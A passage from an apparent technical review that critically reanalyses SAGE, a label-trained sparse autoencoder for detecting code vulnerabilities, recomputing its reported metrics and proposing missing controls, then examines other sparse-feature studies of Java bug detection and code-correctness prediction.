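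TopK is an exception because its latents compete. With k = 1, only the largest pre-activation in each row remains, so z₁ is 1 for the target and 0 in every other row. One TopK latent can thus detect something that no linear probe can. Detection still requires combining the latents, but the activation rule does this instead of the classifier. Given the three directions, the search for the sparsest explanation that Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend also makes z₁ active only for the target.

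The toy dictionary was built by hand, however, and reconstruction training wouldn't favour it, because its encoder makes z₁ active for the +60° feature and the decoder then rebuilds (1.5, 2.6) as (3, 2.6). An SAE with only the two strong directions can rebuild all four hidden states perfectly, because the target's direction is the sum of the other two. It would represent the target by an activity of 1 on both latents, so the four cases would become (1, 1), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), with the target again inside the triangle of the negatives. A linear classifier on these latents would fail just as the linear probe did.

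### No new information, but a useful restriction

The latents contain no information that wasn't already in the hidden state, and they may contain less. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original representation of photographs from the image dataset Imagenette reached an F1 of 0.998 on its training data. The best combinations of SAE latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison isn't exact because the linear classifier had more supervision, but the original representation clearly separated the classes in a way that the SAE features only partly preserved.

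An SAE can contribute a nonlinear map and a prior, which is an assumption about which classifiers are likely to work. A linear probe on CodeLlama-7B fits 4,096 weights. An SAE probe with k = 16 fits only 16, on the assumption that a few directions learned from unlabelled data are enough to describe the target. If that is true, the probe needs fewer labelled functions and is less likely to overfit, but no choice of 16 latents can make up for a dictionary that has none related to vulnerability. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this assumption to help when labels are scarce or noisy, though their tests gave little support for that.

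### How a reconstruction loss can drop a rare, faint signal

An ordinary SAE's training loss is an average over all hidden states. If a feature has strength a and occurs in a share p of hidden states, a latent for it reduces the average squared error by at most about p × a². This limit is 0.9 for a feature with strength 3 that occurs in 10% of hidden states, and 0.0025, or 360 times less, for one with strength 0.5 that occurs in 1%. An SAE with a limited number of latents will therefore use them for strong, frequent features.

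Rarity and faintness cause separate problems. A rare feature may not get a latent because latents for other features reduce the loss more. Faintness is a problem even for a common feature, because activating its latent increases the loss when a² is less than the L0 penalty λ. Widening the SAE helps with rarity only up to a point. Muhamed and colleagues cite work on a very wide SAE that had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. The same work suggested that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a billion latents.

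Fine-tuning on text from the right field makes rare features more common in the training data. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to hidden states that the SAE rebuilds badly:

L_tilted = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t × Lᵢ)]

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as t approaches 0, and the largest single loss as t grows. If 99 hidden states have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.04, while the tilted loss with t = 5 is 4.08. Training on the tilted loss therefore puts much more weight on improving the one bad case.

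Neither remedy needs labels, but the tilted loss may do little for vulnerabilities. It gives more weight to hidden states with a large total error, and leaving out a feature with strength 0.5 adds only 0.25 to that error. A vulnerable function whose ordinary content is easy to reconstruct would therefore get no extra weight. An unsupervised loss cannot distinguish a faint signal that matters from other faint variation.

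### SAGE's task-conditional SAE

Shan and colleagues add the vulnerability label to SAGE's training for this reason. SAGE uses the last token's hidden state and trains a separate SAE at each layer for every combination of backbone and dataset. Each SAE is 16 times as wide as the hidden state, which gives 65,536 latents for CodeLlama-7B. SAGE uses JumpReLU because an L1 penalty would shrink signals that are already weak.

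A linear classifier reads the latents during training, and one loss covers the whole network:

L_total = L_recon + λ L_sparse + γ L_class

L_recon is the squared reconstruction error. L_sparse approximates the share of latents that are active. It applies a steep logistic curve to each latent's pre-activation minus its threshold, which gives nearly 1 for an active latent and nearly 0 for an inactive one, and averages the results. Unlike a count, this curve has a usable gradient. L_class is the classifier's cross-entropy, which a logistic probe also minimises, with a weight for each class.

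The main settings are λ = 0.5, γ = 1.0 and a coefficient of 1.0 that governs the thresholds. Training makes 10 passes through the data, in batches of 256 functions and with a learning rate of 0.0001. L_sparse is an average over all latents and never exceeds 1, so even with λ = 0.5, deactivating one of 65,536 latents lowers the total loss by less than 0.00001. By comparison, a classifier that gives every function a 50% chance of being vulnerable has a cross-entropy of 0.69.

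The class weights are inversely proportional to the number of training functions in each class, scaled to average 1. Shan and colleagues introduce them to deal with rare vulnerabilities, but the BigVul and PrimeVul training sets are already balanced, so both weights are 1 and have no effect. The weights differ only on PreciseBugs, which has four safe samples for each vulnerable one. There, vulnerable samples have a weight of 1.6 and safe ones 0.4.

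The classification loss changes the encoder as well as the classifier. If a vulnerable function gets a probability of only 0.3, the error of 0.7 passes back through the classifier's weights. Training then adjusts the encoder so that active latents with positive weights respond more strongly to such functions and those with negative weights respond less. A latent can therefore continue to represent a faint feature that improves the predictions, even if it hardly improves the reconstruction. Latents that are inactive on that function get no correction from its label, so a useful latent must be active on some vulnerable functions before training on their labels can strengthen it.

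Researchers had trained SAEs with labels before. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) had combined reconstruction, sparsity and prediction losses to predict people's scores on a depression questionnaire from a language model's hidden states. *AlignSAE* (2025) trains on reconstruction alone for 100 epochs, then adds the label loss for another 500. It also assigns one latent to each of six labelled relations in advance. SAGE's classifier, by contrast, can spread the vulnerability signal over any of its latents.

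Once training ends, SAGE no longer needs the decoder. A function's score is

s = v·JumpReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + c

where v and c are the classifier's weights and constant. This is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on labelled examples. The reconstruction and sparsity losses act as penalties that limit what the hidden layer can learn. They may well be useful penalties, since the encoder has to keep describing the whole hidden state and can't adapt to the labels alone. But SAGE is a supervised nonlinear classifier, and a linear probe differs from it in more than the use of sparse features.

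SAGE is also a large classifier for the amount of training data it has. For CodeLlama-7B, its encoder and decoder together have about 537 million weights, while the BigVul training set supplies 16,296 hidden states, one per function. That is about one hidden state for every four latents, compared with about 2,500 per latent for Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. With so few examples, the latents may not form a general dictionary of code concepts, and many could describe peculiarities of individual training functions. SAGE can still classify well, with 82% precision on BigVul, but this makes its latents weaker evidence about how the backbone represents vulnerabilities. A network of the same width, trained on the same hidden states with only the classification loss, would be a closer comparison than the linear probe.

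## What the ablation of SAGE shows

Shan and colleagues report that SAGE's MCC was 319% higher than Claude Opus 4.5's on BigVul and 318% higher on PreciseBugs. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that they prompted for verdicts, had an MCC of 0.18 on BigVul and 0.03 on PreciseBugs. On BigVul, SAGE's MCC was 84% higher than that of a linear probe on the same backbone. The probe's scores come from an ablation, in which Shan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SAGE and measured how the results changed.

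### The reported scores

The ablation covers four backbones of 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder. The fine-tuning variant trains the backbone. The unsupervised SAE trains without the classification loss, and the two pooling variants use the mean or maximum over all tokens instead of the last token. The paper doesn't specify which classifier reads the unsupervised latents. It also doesn't make clear whether the pooling variants keep the SAE, though they presumably do.

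These are the results for CodeLlama-7B, with precision, recall and balanced accuracy in percent:

| Variant | BigVul: precision / recall | Balanced accuracy | MCC | PrimeVul: precision / recall | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.87 / 90.26 | 72.02 | 0.207 | 4.50 / 84.82 | 69.54 | 0.122 |
| Linear probe | 25.28 / 76.87 | 81.71 | 0.388 | 6.08 / 69.76 | 72.67 | 0.153 |
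| Unsupervised SAE | 74.62 / 55.45 | 77.17 | 0.626 | 14.31 / 29.33 | 62.67 | 0.179 |
| Mean pooling | 59.43 / 72.61 | 84.83 | 0.634 | 13.48 / 46.63 | 69.93 | 0.221 |
| Maximum pooling | 33.21 / 43.98 | 69.37 | 0.340 | 15.50 / 23.31 | 60.22 | 0.168 |
| Full SAGE | 82.02 / 77.82 | 88.40 | 0.787 | 17.87 / 32.42 | 64.52 | 0.238 |

The other backbones follow a similar pattern. On BigVul, precision is 25% to 30% for the linear probes, 70% to 80% for the unsupervised SAEs and 77% to 87% for full SAGE. On PrimeVul, it is about 6% for the probes, 14% to 15% for the unsupervised SAEs and 18% to 19% for full SAGE.

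Shan and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can't separate the vulnerability signal from everything else in the hidden state. They argue that the SAE raises precision by filtering out noise, and that the classification loss restores the recall that the unsupervised SAE lost.

Balanced accuracy, however, is lower for the unsupervised SAE than for the probe on both datasets, by 4.5 points on BigVul and 10 points on PrimeVul. On PrimeVul, every linear probe also has a higher balanced accuracy than full SAGE with the same backbone. Three of the four probes beat every method in the paper's main comparison, where the best balanced accuracy was Claude Opus 4.5's 73.7%.

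Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. A fine-tuned backbone can learn anything a linear probe on its last layer can, so its lower scores are probably due to how it was trained. Shan and colleagues trained for three epochs and used blocks of 512 tokens, which are shorter than the average PrimeVul function.

### Separating ranking from the threshold

The unsupervised SAE has higher precision and lower recall than the probe. Raising a single classifier's threshold usually has the same effect, so the difference could come from better ranking, a stricter threshold or both.

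The false positive rate (FPR), which can be calculated from recall and balanced accuracy, shows how much the thresholds differ. For CodeLlama on BigVul, it is 13.5% for the probe, 1.1% for the unsupervised SAE and 1.0% for full SAGE. With 17 safe functions for every vulnerable one, a classifier with an FPR of 13.5% can't have a precision above about 30%, even with perfect recall. The same limit would apply to SAGE if its threshold were lenient enough to give that FPR.

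D-prime gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold, provided that the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Shan and colleagues don't report it, but under that assumption it can be calculated from their figures:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For the CodeLlama probe on BigVul, 13.5% of safe functions score above the threshold, so the threshold lies 1.11 standard deviations above their mean. Among vulnerable functions, 76.9% score above it, so it lies 0.73 standard deviations below their mean. The two means are therefore 1.84 standard deviations apart. The same calculation for the other variants gives these estimates:

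| Dataset and backbone | Linear probe | Unsupervised SAE | Mean pooling | Full SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, CodeLlama | 1.84 | 2.42 | 2.49 | 3.09 |
| BigVul, Mistral | 1.64 | 2.32 | 2.28 | 2.77 |
| BigVul, Llama 3.1 | 1.92 | 2.32 | 2.27 | 2.93 |
| BigVul, Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.87 | 2.53 | 2.48 | 3.02 |
| PrimeVul, CodeLlama | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| PrimeVul, Mistral | 1.32 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
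| PrimeVul, Llama 3.1 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| PrimeVul, Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

On PrimeVul, the CodeLlama probe and the unsupervised SAE separate the classes equally well. The SAE's precision is more than twice as high only because it flags 4.0% of safe functions and the probe flags 24.4%. With a threshold that flagged 4.0% of safe functions, the probe would have a recall of about 29% and a precision of about 14%, the same as the SAE. The probe's MCC would also rise from 0.15 to 0.18, so the SAE's higher MCC isn't evidence of better ranking either. With the other three backbones, the unsupervised SAE is slightly worse than the probe.

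Full SAGE has a higher d-prime than the probe on all four backbones, but only by 0.02 to 0.16. The PrimeVul test set contains about 550 vulnerable functions, which gives each estimate a standard error of about 0.06, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. At the same false positive rate as full SAGE, the CodeLlama probe would have a precision of about 15%, compared with SAGE's 18%.

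The estimates also explain why balanced accuracy falls. Under the same assumption, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold lies halfway between the two class means, and the CodeLlama probe's threshold on PrimeVul is almost exactly there. Moving SAGE's threshold to the halfway point would raise its balanced accuracy from 64.5% to about 75%. SAGE's low balanced accuracy on PrimeVul therefore doesn't mean it ranks functions worse than the probe.

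It isn't clear why the thresholds differ so much. All the classifiers learned from balanced training sets, which normally puts the threshold where a classifier misses about as many vulnerable functions as it wrongly flags safe ones. The CodeLlama probe misses 30% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 24% of safe ones, whereas the unsupervised SAE misses 71% and wrongly flags 4%. Shan and colleagues may have set the thresholds differently, but the paper doesn't describe how they set them. Overfitting could also be a cause. If many latents respond only to particular vulnerable functions from the training set, new vulnerable functions may activate few of them and receive low scores.

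### How far the normal assumption matters

If vulnerable functions are more varied than safe ones, their scores may also be more spread out. A stricter threshold would then reduce the probe's recall by less than the d-prime calculation implies. On PrimeVul, the probe would match full SAGE if the standard deviation of scores were just 2% to 17% larger for vulnerable functions than for safe ones, depending on the backbone. SAGE's advantage there may therefore depend on the calculation's assumption that both groups have equal spread.

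Full SAGE's advantage on BigVul is much more secure. With CodeLlama, SAGE catches slightly more vulnerable functions than the probe (77.8% against 76.9%) while flagging about one-thirteenth as many safe ones. Raising the probe's threshold could reduce its false positives but can't increase its recall, so no threshold can make it match SAGE on both. The same is true with Mistral. With Llama and Qwen, SAGE's recall is three to seven points lower than the probe's. To match SAGE there, the probe would have to cut its false positive rate at least fifteenfold while losing no more than those three to seven points of recall, which is unlikely.

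The gain from the unsupervised SAE on BigVul is less certain. The probe would match it if the vulnerable functions' scores were 1.7 to 2.5 times as spread out as the safe functions'. That is a large difference, but only the full score distributions could rule it out.

### What the BigVul gain may reflect

Full SAGE's d-prime is about 1.1 higher than the probe's on BigVul, averaged over the four backbones, but only 0.08 higher on PrimeVul. If sparse features recovered a general vulnerability signal, we would expect a clear gain on both datasets.

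One possible explanation is that SAGE recognises functions that security commits tend to change, whether or not those functions are vulnerable, as LineVul apparently did in Zhang and Chen's tests on BigVul. PrimeVul's stricter labelling rules leave less of this pattern to learn. The linear probe learned from the same labels as SAGE, but a nonlinear classifier may make more use of this pattern.

Similar functions in the training and test sets are another possible cause. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* found that between 17% and 99% of the samples in four widely used datasets were duplicates. In *Beyond the Diff*'s dataset, a random split leaves 57% of vulnerable test functions with a near-duplicate in training, and for 50% that near-duplicate is their own fixed version. Shan and colleagues' similarity filter should catch the closest copies, but it leaves functions with a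 similarity of 0.7. With 65,536 latents, SAGE has enough capacity to learn a separate response to each small family of related functions, while a linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

Project style could also help a classifier. The Linux kernel supplies 75% of the vulnerable C/C++ functions in the largest version of the *Beyond the Diff* dataset, so recognising kernel code could help a classifier even if it recognised no flaws. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that BigVul covers 348 projects and advises caution with results based on BigVul. Shan and colleagues don't mention keeping each project entirely in the training set or the test set.

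None of this proves that SAGE's gain is an artefact. The BigVul training set is nearly twice as large as PrimeVul's, which could matter a great deal for an SAE with hundreds of millions of weights. PrimeVul's functions are also longer on average. Researchers could test for an artefact by scoring SAGE and the probe on Zhang and Chen's corrected labels and on projects absent from training. They could also train a classifier on word counts alone, as *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* proposes. Word counts reveal little about whether a length check is in the right place, so a high score would mean that other properties of the code predict the labels.

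Even on PrimeVul, some of the measured separation probably comes from what the functions do. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a dense probe on PrimeVul functions and tested it on 435 pairs of vulnerable and benign versions of the same function. Their best single-model setting, using GLM-5.3-Flash, had 60% accuracy and a 40% false positive rate, or a d-prime of about 0.5. Shan and colleagues' probes reached 1.2 to 1.3 with much smaller backbones, but their test set contains mostly unrelated safe functions, so differences in general content can help the probes.

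### Errors in the tables and the PreciseBugs results

MCC can be calculated from precision, recall and balanced accuracy, so the published values can be checked. On BigVul, the calculated and published values match for the CodeLlama probe, unsupervised SAE and full SAGE. On PrimeVul, Shan and colleagues report an MCC of 0.2375 for full SAGE with CodeLlama and present it as a new record, but the other figures in that row give 0.218. If 0.218 is correct, SAGE with Qwen has the highest score, at 0.2245.

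The correction also puts the MCC of SAGE with CodeLlama just below the mean-pooling variant's 0.2205. Mean pooling has a slightly higher d-prime here too, 1.41 against 1.37. Full SAGE beats mean pooling on every backbone on BigVul, which supports Shan and colleagues' choice of the last token, but the results on PrimeVul are less consistent.

The errors are larger on PreciseBugs. The same three figures also reveal the prevalence in the test data, which should be the same for every variant but isn't:

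| PreciseBugs result | Precision | Implied prevalence | Published MCC | Recalculated MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, CodeLlama | 15.4% | 17% | -0.006 | -0.006 |
| Unsupervised SAE, CodeLlama | 20.9% | 21% | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| Full SAGE, CodeLlama | 23.5% | 21% | 0.105 | 0.079 |
| Full SAGE, Mistral | 22.6% | 21% | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Full SAGE, Llama 3.1 | 24.9% | 21% | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Full SAGE, Qwen2.5-Coder | 22.9% | 21% | 0.099 | 0.071 |
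| Maximum pooling, Qwen2.5-Coder | 19.8% | 17% | 0.000 | 0.121 |

The SAE and SAGE figures fit a test set with 579 vulnerable samples out of 2,775, the size Shan and colleagues give for PreciseBugs. The CodeLlama probe's figures fit a test set with 94 out of 560, and imply that the probe flagged only 13 samples, two of them correctly. The rise in precision from 15% for the probe to 21% for the unsupervised SAE isn't an improvement, because each figure is close to the share of vulnerable samples in its own test data. Flagging samples at random would do about as well.

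Full SAGE's balanced accuracy on PreciseBugs is between 54% and 57%, with a standard error of about one point. This is better than guessing, but not enough for a useful detector. Shan and colleagues attribute maximum pooling's MCC of zero to strong noise in the hidden states. But the zero for Qwen is inconsistent with the other figures published for Qwen, which imply an MCC of 0.121. That is slightly higher than any SAGE result, though less precise because the test set is smaller. Maximum pooling flags nothing with CodeLlama and everything with Llama, so its MCC is zero in both cases, regardless of how well its scores rank the samples.

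Shan and colleagues suggest that SAGE does poorly on PreciseBugs because the backbones lack knowledge of new kinds of attack. But results from Melo and colleagues suggest that the hidden states contain relevant information. On C pairs from PreciseBugs, a single direction ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one nearly as often as on DeltaSecommits. However, ranking two versions of the same code is much easier than classifying unrelated samples.

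Sample length may also be a problem. *Security Vulnerability Detection with Multitask Self-Instructed Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its PreciseBugs windows average 356 lines, compared with 30 for BigVul's functions. Shan and colleagues' windows hold up to 4,096 tokens, and SAGE has to detect a flaw anywhere in them from the last token's hidden state.

Shan and colleagues also report that SAGE transfers across 13 programming languages, though one has no test samples. According to their class ratios, Kotlin and Rust each have only one vulnerable test sample, so a single prediction largely determines the result for each language. They advise treating the results for the languages with the fewest samples as case studies.

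### Top latents, layers and signal-to-noise ratio

Shan and colleagues tested how many latents SAGE needs. They selected those that were clearly active on vulnerable samples but not on safe ones, ranked them by mean activity on vulnerable samples, and kept the top K. About 220 latents were enough to recover 95% of SAGE's best performance. That is 0.3% of a 65,536-latent dictionary, and few enough for researchers to inspect one by one.

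SAGE used the vulnerability label to train the latents, so the ablation doesn't show that the backbone itself represents vulnerability with a small set of features. The selected latents could also respond to a project or a coding style. Shan and colleagues don't say which samples they used to select the latents. If they used the test set, its labels influenced the result. They also don't compare the top latents with others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this comparison for text classification by testing probes on 20 randomly chosen active latents and on the full hidden state. It also repeats the selection in every training fold and averages results over five random seeds.

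SAGE performed best on BigVul at layers 4 to 8 of CodeLlama's 32, and the peak stayed in that range when Shan and colleagues varied the main training settings. An unusual setting is therefore unlikely to have produced the peak, but this doesn't show what information SAGE uses at those layers. The peak is in the first quarter of the model, whereas the four layers Lbath and Amini chose by cross-validation for PrimeVul lie between 38% and 85% of the way through their models. The comparison is rough because the backbones differ, but an early peak would fit a classifier that relies on fairly simple properties of BigVul's code.

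Shan and colleagues also varied the sparsity weight, the classification weight, the coefficient that governs the thresholds and the width of the SAE, again with CodeLlama on BigVul. Performance was stable and peaked at a sparsity weight of 0.5 and a classification weight of 1.0. It also improved as the SAE became wider, up to 16 times the hidden state's width. They conclude that separating vulnerability from other content requires the larger space. But any network with one hidden layer can fit more complicated boundaries as that layer gets wider, so the result doesn't show that the latents represent separate concepts.

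The paper describes training and test sets but no validation set. If Shan and colleagues chose the layer and these settings by their test scores, SAGE's reported results are too high. Ribeiro and colleagues found that choosing this way made a difference of about five points for code correctness, whereas Lbath and Amini saw a difference of less than half a point when they restricted the choice of layers to the training folds.

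The 12.7-fold rise in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) on PreciseBugs may be very small in absolute terms. SAGE's d-prime of about 0.25 with CodeLlama on that dataset corresponds to an SNR of 0.03. A 12.7-fold rise to 0.03 would have started from 0.0025, a d-prime of 0.07. The two classes can therefore still overlap almost completely after a large relative gain. This estimate assumes that the latents have the same SNR as SAGE's final score, which may not be true. The paper also doesn't specify whether Shan and colleagues measured the SNR on training or test files. SAGE's training separates the classes on the training files, so the SNR could be high there even if the classes are poorly separated on new code.

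### Controls missing from the paper

The paper lacks several comparisons that would separate the effect of sparse features from other differences between SAGE and the probe. The Blockchain and Distributed Security Lab, a research group at Shandong University, lists SAGE's code as public. The code might show settings the paper leaves out, and other researchers could use it to add the missing comparisons.

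The most useful comparison would be with a properly tuned linear probe. Shan and colleagues don't report the probe's layer, the strength of its penalty or whether they adjusted its threshold. If the probe used the last layer, it was at a disadvantage, because they found that the signal was weakest in the last layers. A fair comparison would choose the layer separately for the probe and for SAGE, using the same validation functions, and set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate. It could also give the probe a better pooling rule. In Lbath and Amini's tests on PrimeVul pairs, replacing learned attention pooling with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, more than any other change they made within the probe.

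A weak probe might also explain why the unsupervised SAE did so well on BigVul. In *ProbeSAE*, Malandri, Mercorio and Serino fine-tuned existing SAEs with a joint loss much like SAGE's because classifiers on SAE features tended to do worse than dense linear probes. Their tasks were outside code, so the opposite result on BigVul is possible, but their finding is a reason to check how strong Shan and colleagues' probe was.

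The next comparison is with an ordinary neural network that has SAGE's width and activation rule but is trained only on the classification loss. If it matched SAGE, the reconstruction and sparsity losses would not be needed for the gain. Sternfeld and colleagues probed with logistic regression and with neural networks of up to 1,024 units per layer. Melo and colleagues tried a network with 64 hidden units, which did no better than a linear probe. Neither result is much evidence about how a network with 65,536 hidden units would perform when trained on BigVul.

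A random dictionary would test whether the SAE's learned directions matter. Researchers would fix the encoder's weights at random values, choose thresholds that leave as many latents active as in the unsupervised SAE, and train only the final classifier. The random latents would still give that classifier a wide, sparse and nonlinear version of the hidden state. If the classifier did as well with them as with the unsupervised SAE's latents, the gain would come from that expansion and not from anything the SAE learned about code.

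Shuffling the labels could isolate the effect of SAGE's classification loss. *X-LocVul* (2026) uses this control for a vulnerability detector that also learns to predict the type of flaw. Shuffling the types keeps the second training task but removes its connection to the code, so any remaining benefit must come from a general effect of training on two tasks. For SAGE, researchers could shuffle the vulnerability labels while training the SAE, then fit a new classifier on the latents with the correct labels. On BigVul with CodeLlama, the classification loss raises d-prime from 2.42 to 3.09. If a similar gain remained with shuffled labels, the loss would not be working as Shan and colleagues describe.

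The ablation also reports only one result for each combination of variant, backbone and dataset, with no repeated random seeds or confidence intervals. Saving the score of every test function would allow full precision-recall curves and a comparison of all the variants at the same recall. Measured AUROCs, which require no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, could also replace the d-prime estimates.

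## Other studies that read code properties from sparse features

SAGE's SAE learned from the vulnerability labels, so its results don't show how well ordinary sparse features describe code. Other researchers have used ready-made SAEs, trained without labels, to detect bugs, predict whether a model's code will be correct and identify what a variable does. Only the study of variables compares its SAE with a probe on the same raw hidden states, a comparison needed to tell whether the SAE helped.

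### Bugs in Java functions

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used two small general-purpose models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. The ready-made SAEs have 24,576 latents per layer for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma. The bugs come from Defects4J and GitBug-Java, which contain real bugs from open-source projects, and from the Java version of HumanEval, where the bugs are artificial. Each bug is in a single function and comes with a patched version, so half of the snippets are buggy.

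To select latents, the researchers compared the two versions of each function in the training set:

Δⱼ = mean of |zⱼ(buggy) − zⱼ(patched)|

They kept the k latents with the largest Δⱼ and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and so can use latents in combination. Δⱼ takes the absolute value of the difference within each pair, unlike the gap between class means that Kantamneni and colleagues use. If a latent rises by 2 in half of the fixes and falls by 2 in the other half, its Δⱼ is 2 even though its mean is the same for buggy and patched code. The ranking therefore favours latents that change when code is edited, whether or not they separate the classes.

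| Dataset | Bugs | Snippets in the test set | Backbone | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 36 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | about 195 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval (Java) | 162 | about 65 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

Labeling every sample "buggy" in a balanced dataset gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, so the HumanEval score is no evidence that the classifier learned anything.

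The best score, an F1 of 0.89, comes from the smallest test set. The 90 bugs in GitBug-Java give 180 snippets, and a 20% test set contains 36 of them. An F1 of 0.89 could mean that the classifier found 16 of 18 bugs and raised two false alarms, which would make it correct on 32 of 36 snippets. The 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from 75% to 96%.

The paper also doesn't describe a validation set, although the researchers tried every layer of both models and several values of k. If they chose the best setting by its test score, the reported result is too high. With a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error on 36 snippets is about 7 points, so the best of 26 equally good layers would score about 14 points too high if the layers made independent errors, and somewhat less if they shared many errors.

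Melo and colleagues also split the data randomly and don't mention keeping each bug and its patch together. If they split the snippets individually, the training set contained the other version of about four in five test snippets, with the opposite label. That would probably lower the scores, but having related functions from the same project in both sets could raise them.

Some baselines used TF-IDF, which represents a snippet by its token counts and gives rare tokens more weight, with a random forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier. The others were fine-tuned code and text models, namely GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT. The SAE classifiers generally did better than the baselines, but on GitBug-Java the fine-tuned models had only 144 training snippets for up to 345 million parameters. None of the baselines used the hidden states of GPT-2 Small or Gemma, so the advantage could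 come from those hidden states rather than the SAE. A random forest trained on the raw hidden states would distinguish between these explanations. The same group's 2026 study of C functions tested probes on raw hidden states, but did not test SAEs.

Melo and colleagues also trained classifiers on one dataset, tested them on another, and reported the relative change in F1. This change can be small even when a classifier fails completely on the new dataset. For example, a classifier with an F1 of 0.76 on its original dataset would still score 0.67 on the new one if it labeled everything there "buggy", a drop of only 12%.

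The researchers are cautious about what their latents represent. They cite Heap and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can produce latents that seem about as interpretable as those from trained models. Latents that predict bugs might therefore reflect token statistics rather than anything the backbone has learned about bugs. One of the paper's examples fits this concern. A GPT-2 latent activates strongly where a function joins strings to build a database address. The bug is that the function adds a slash even when no database name follows. The patched version joins the same strings in a slightly different place, so a latent for string joining would be active in both versions.

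### Whether a model's code will be correct

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng looked for single latents that predict whether Gemma-2-2B will solve a programming problem. The problems came from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 basic Python tasks. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests for its problem. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, and encoded it with an existing JumpReLU SAE. They used 50% of the problems to select latents, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40% for the analysis.

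They first removed latents that were active on more than 2% of a general text sample. To find predictor latents, they ranked the rest by a t-statistic:

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a latent's non-zero activities in each class, and N is the number of programs in the class. The highest t was 5.1 for a correct-code latent and 5.7 for an incorrect-code latent. These values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search covered 26 layers with about 16,000 latents each. Among 400,000 independent latents with no relation to correctness, the largest t would typically be about 4.7. The real number of candidates is smaller because many latents are never active on these prompts, but the scores on held-out problems are still better evidence than these t values.

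Both latents had an AUROC of about 0.6 there, but their F1 scores were 0.821 for detecting incorrect code and 0.504 for detecting correct code. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

The published precision and recall make it possible to check this conclusion. Together with the paper's other percentages, they imply a held-out set of 272 incorrect and 116 correct programs:

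| Latent | Alarms on incorrect programs | Alarms on correct programs | F1 | F1 if every program raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects incorrect code | 268 of 272 | 113 of 116 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Detects correct code | 169 of 272 | 96 of 116 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The error detector flags almost every program as incorrect. Its F1 is high because 70% of the programs are incorrect, and flagging every program would score slightly higher. Its MCC is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the latent that detects correct code. The two latents rank programs about equally well, so the difference in F1 comes from class proportions and thresholds and doesn't show that detecting errors is easier than confirming correctness.

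Tahimic and Cheng also report that the F1 for error detection rose from 0.821 to 0.986 when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. But the prompt is the same at every temperature, so the latent's activity is too, and only the labels change. A detector that flags every program reaches an F1 of 0.986 when 97% of the programs fail.

These latents, like Di Cicco's dense probe, are computed from the prompt alone, so they can at best predict which problems are hard for the model. The dense probe had a much higher AUROC, but on a different model and other problems. A fair comparison would be a logistic regression on the same Gemma hidden states, which the paper doesn't include. Identifying hard problems also has limited use. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested six predictors,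 including probes on raw hidden states. For program correctness, the predictors transferred between benchmarks largely by detecting problems on which the model tends to fail, and they had limited success at ranking several programs for the same problem.

*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses sparse features from generated code. For each line, it builds a graph of how strongly the active features influence the model's output, then computes summary statistics such as the number of influential features. Its classifier uses these statistics along with the probability of the model's top token and the entropy of the model's output. To tell whether the sparse features improve the classifier's score, researchers would need a baseline that uses only those last two inputs, which measure the model's confidence.

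### What steering and weight changes add

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the hidden state while the model writes. Tahimic and Cheng chose different latents for steering, based on the share of correct programs on which a latent was active minus the share of incorrect programs on which it was active. The best latent for correct code had a difference of 22 percentage points. Adding its direction fixed 11 of the incorrect programs (4.0%) and broke 17 of the correct ones (14.7%), a net loss of six correct programs.

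The researchers suggest steering only when the error detector flags a program. At the reported threshold, this would be nearly the same as steering every time, since the detector flags 381 of the 388 programs.

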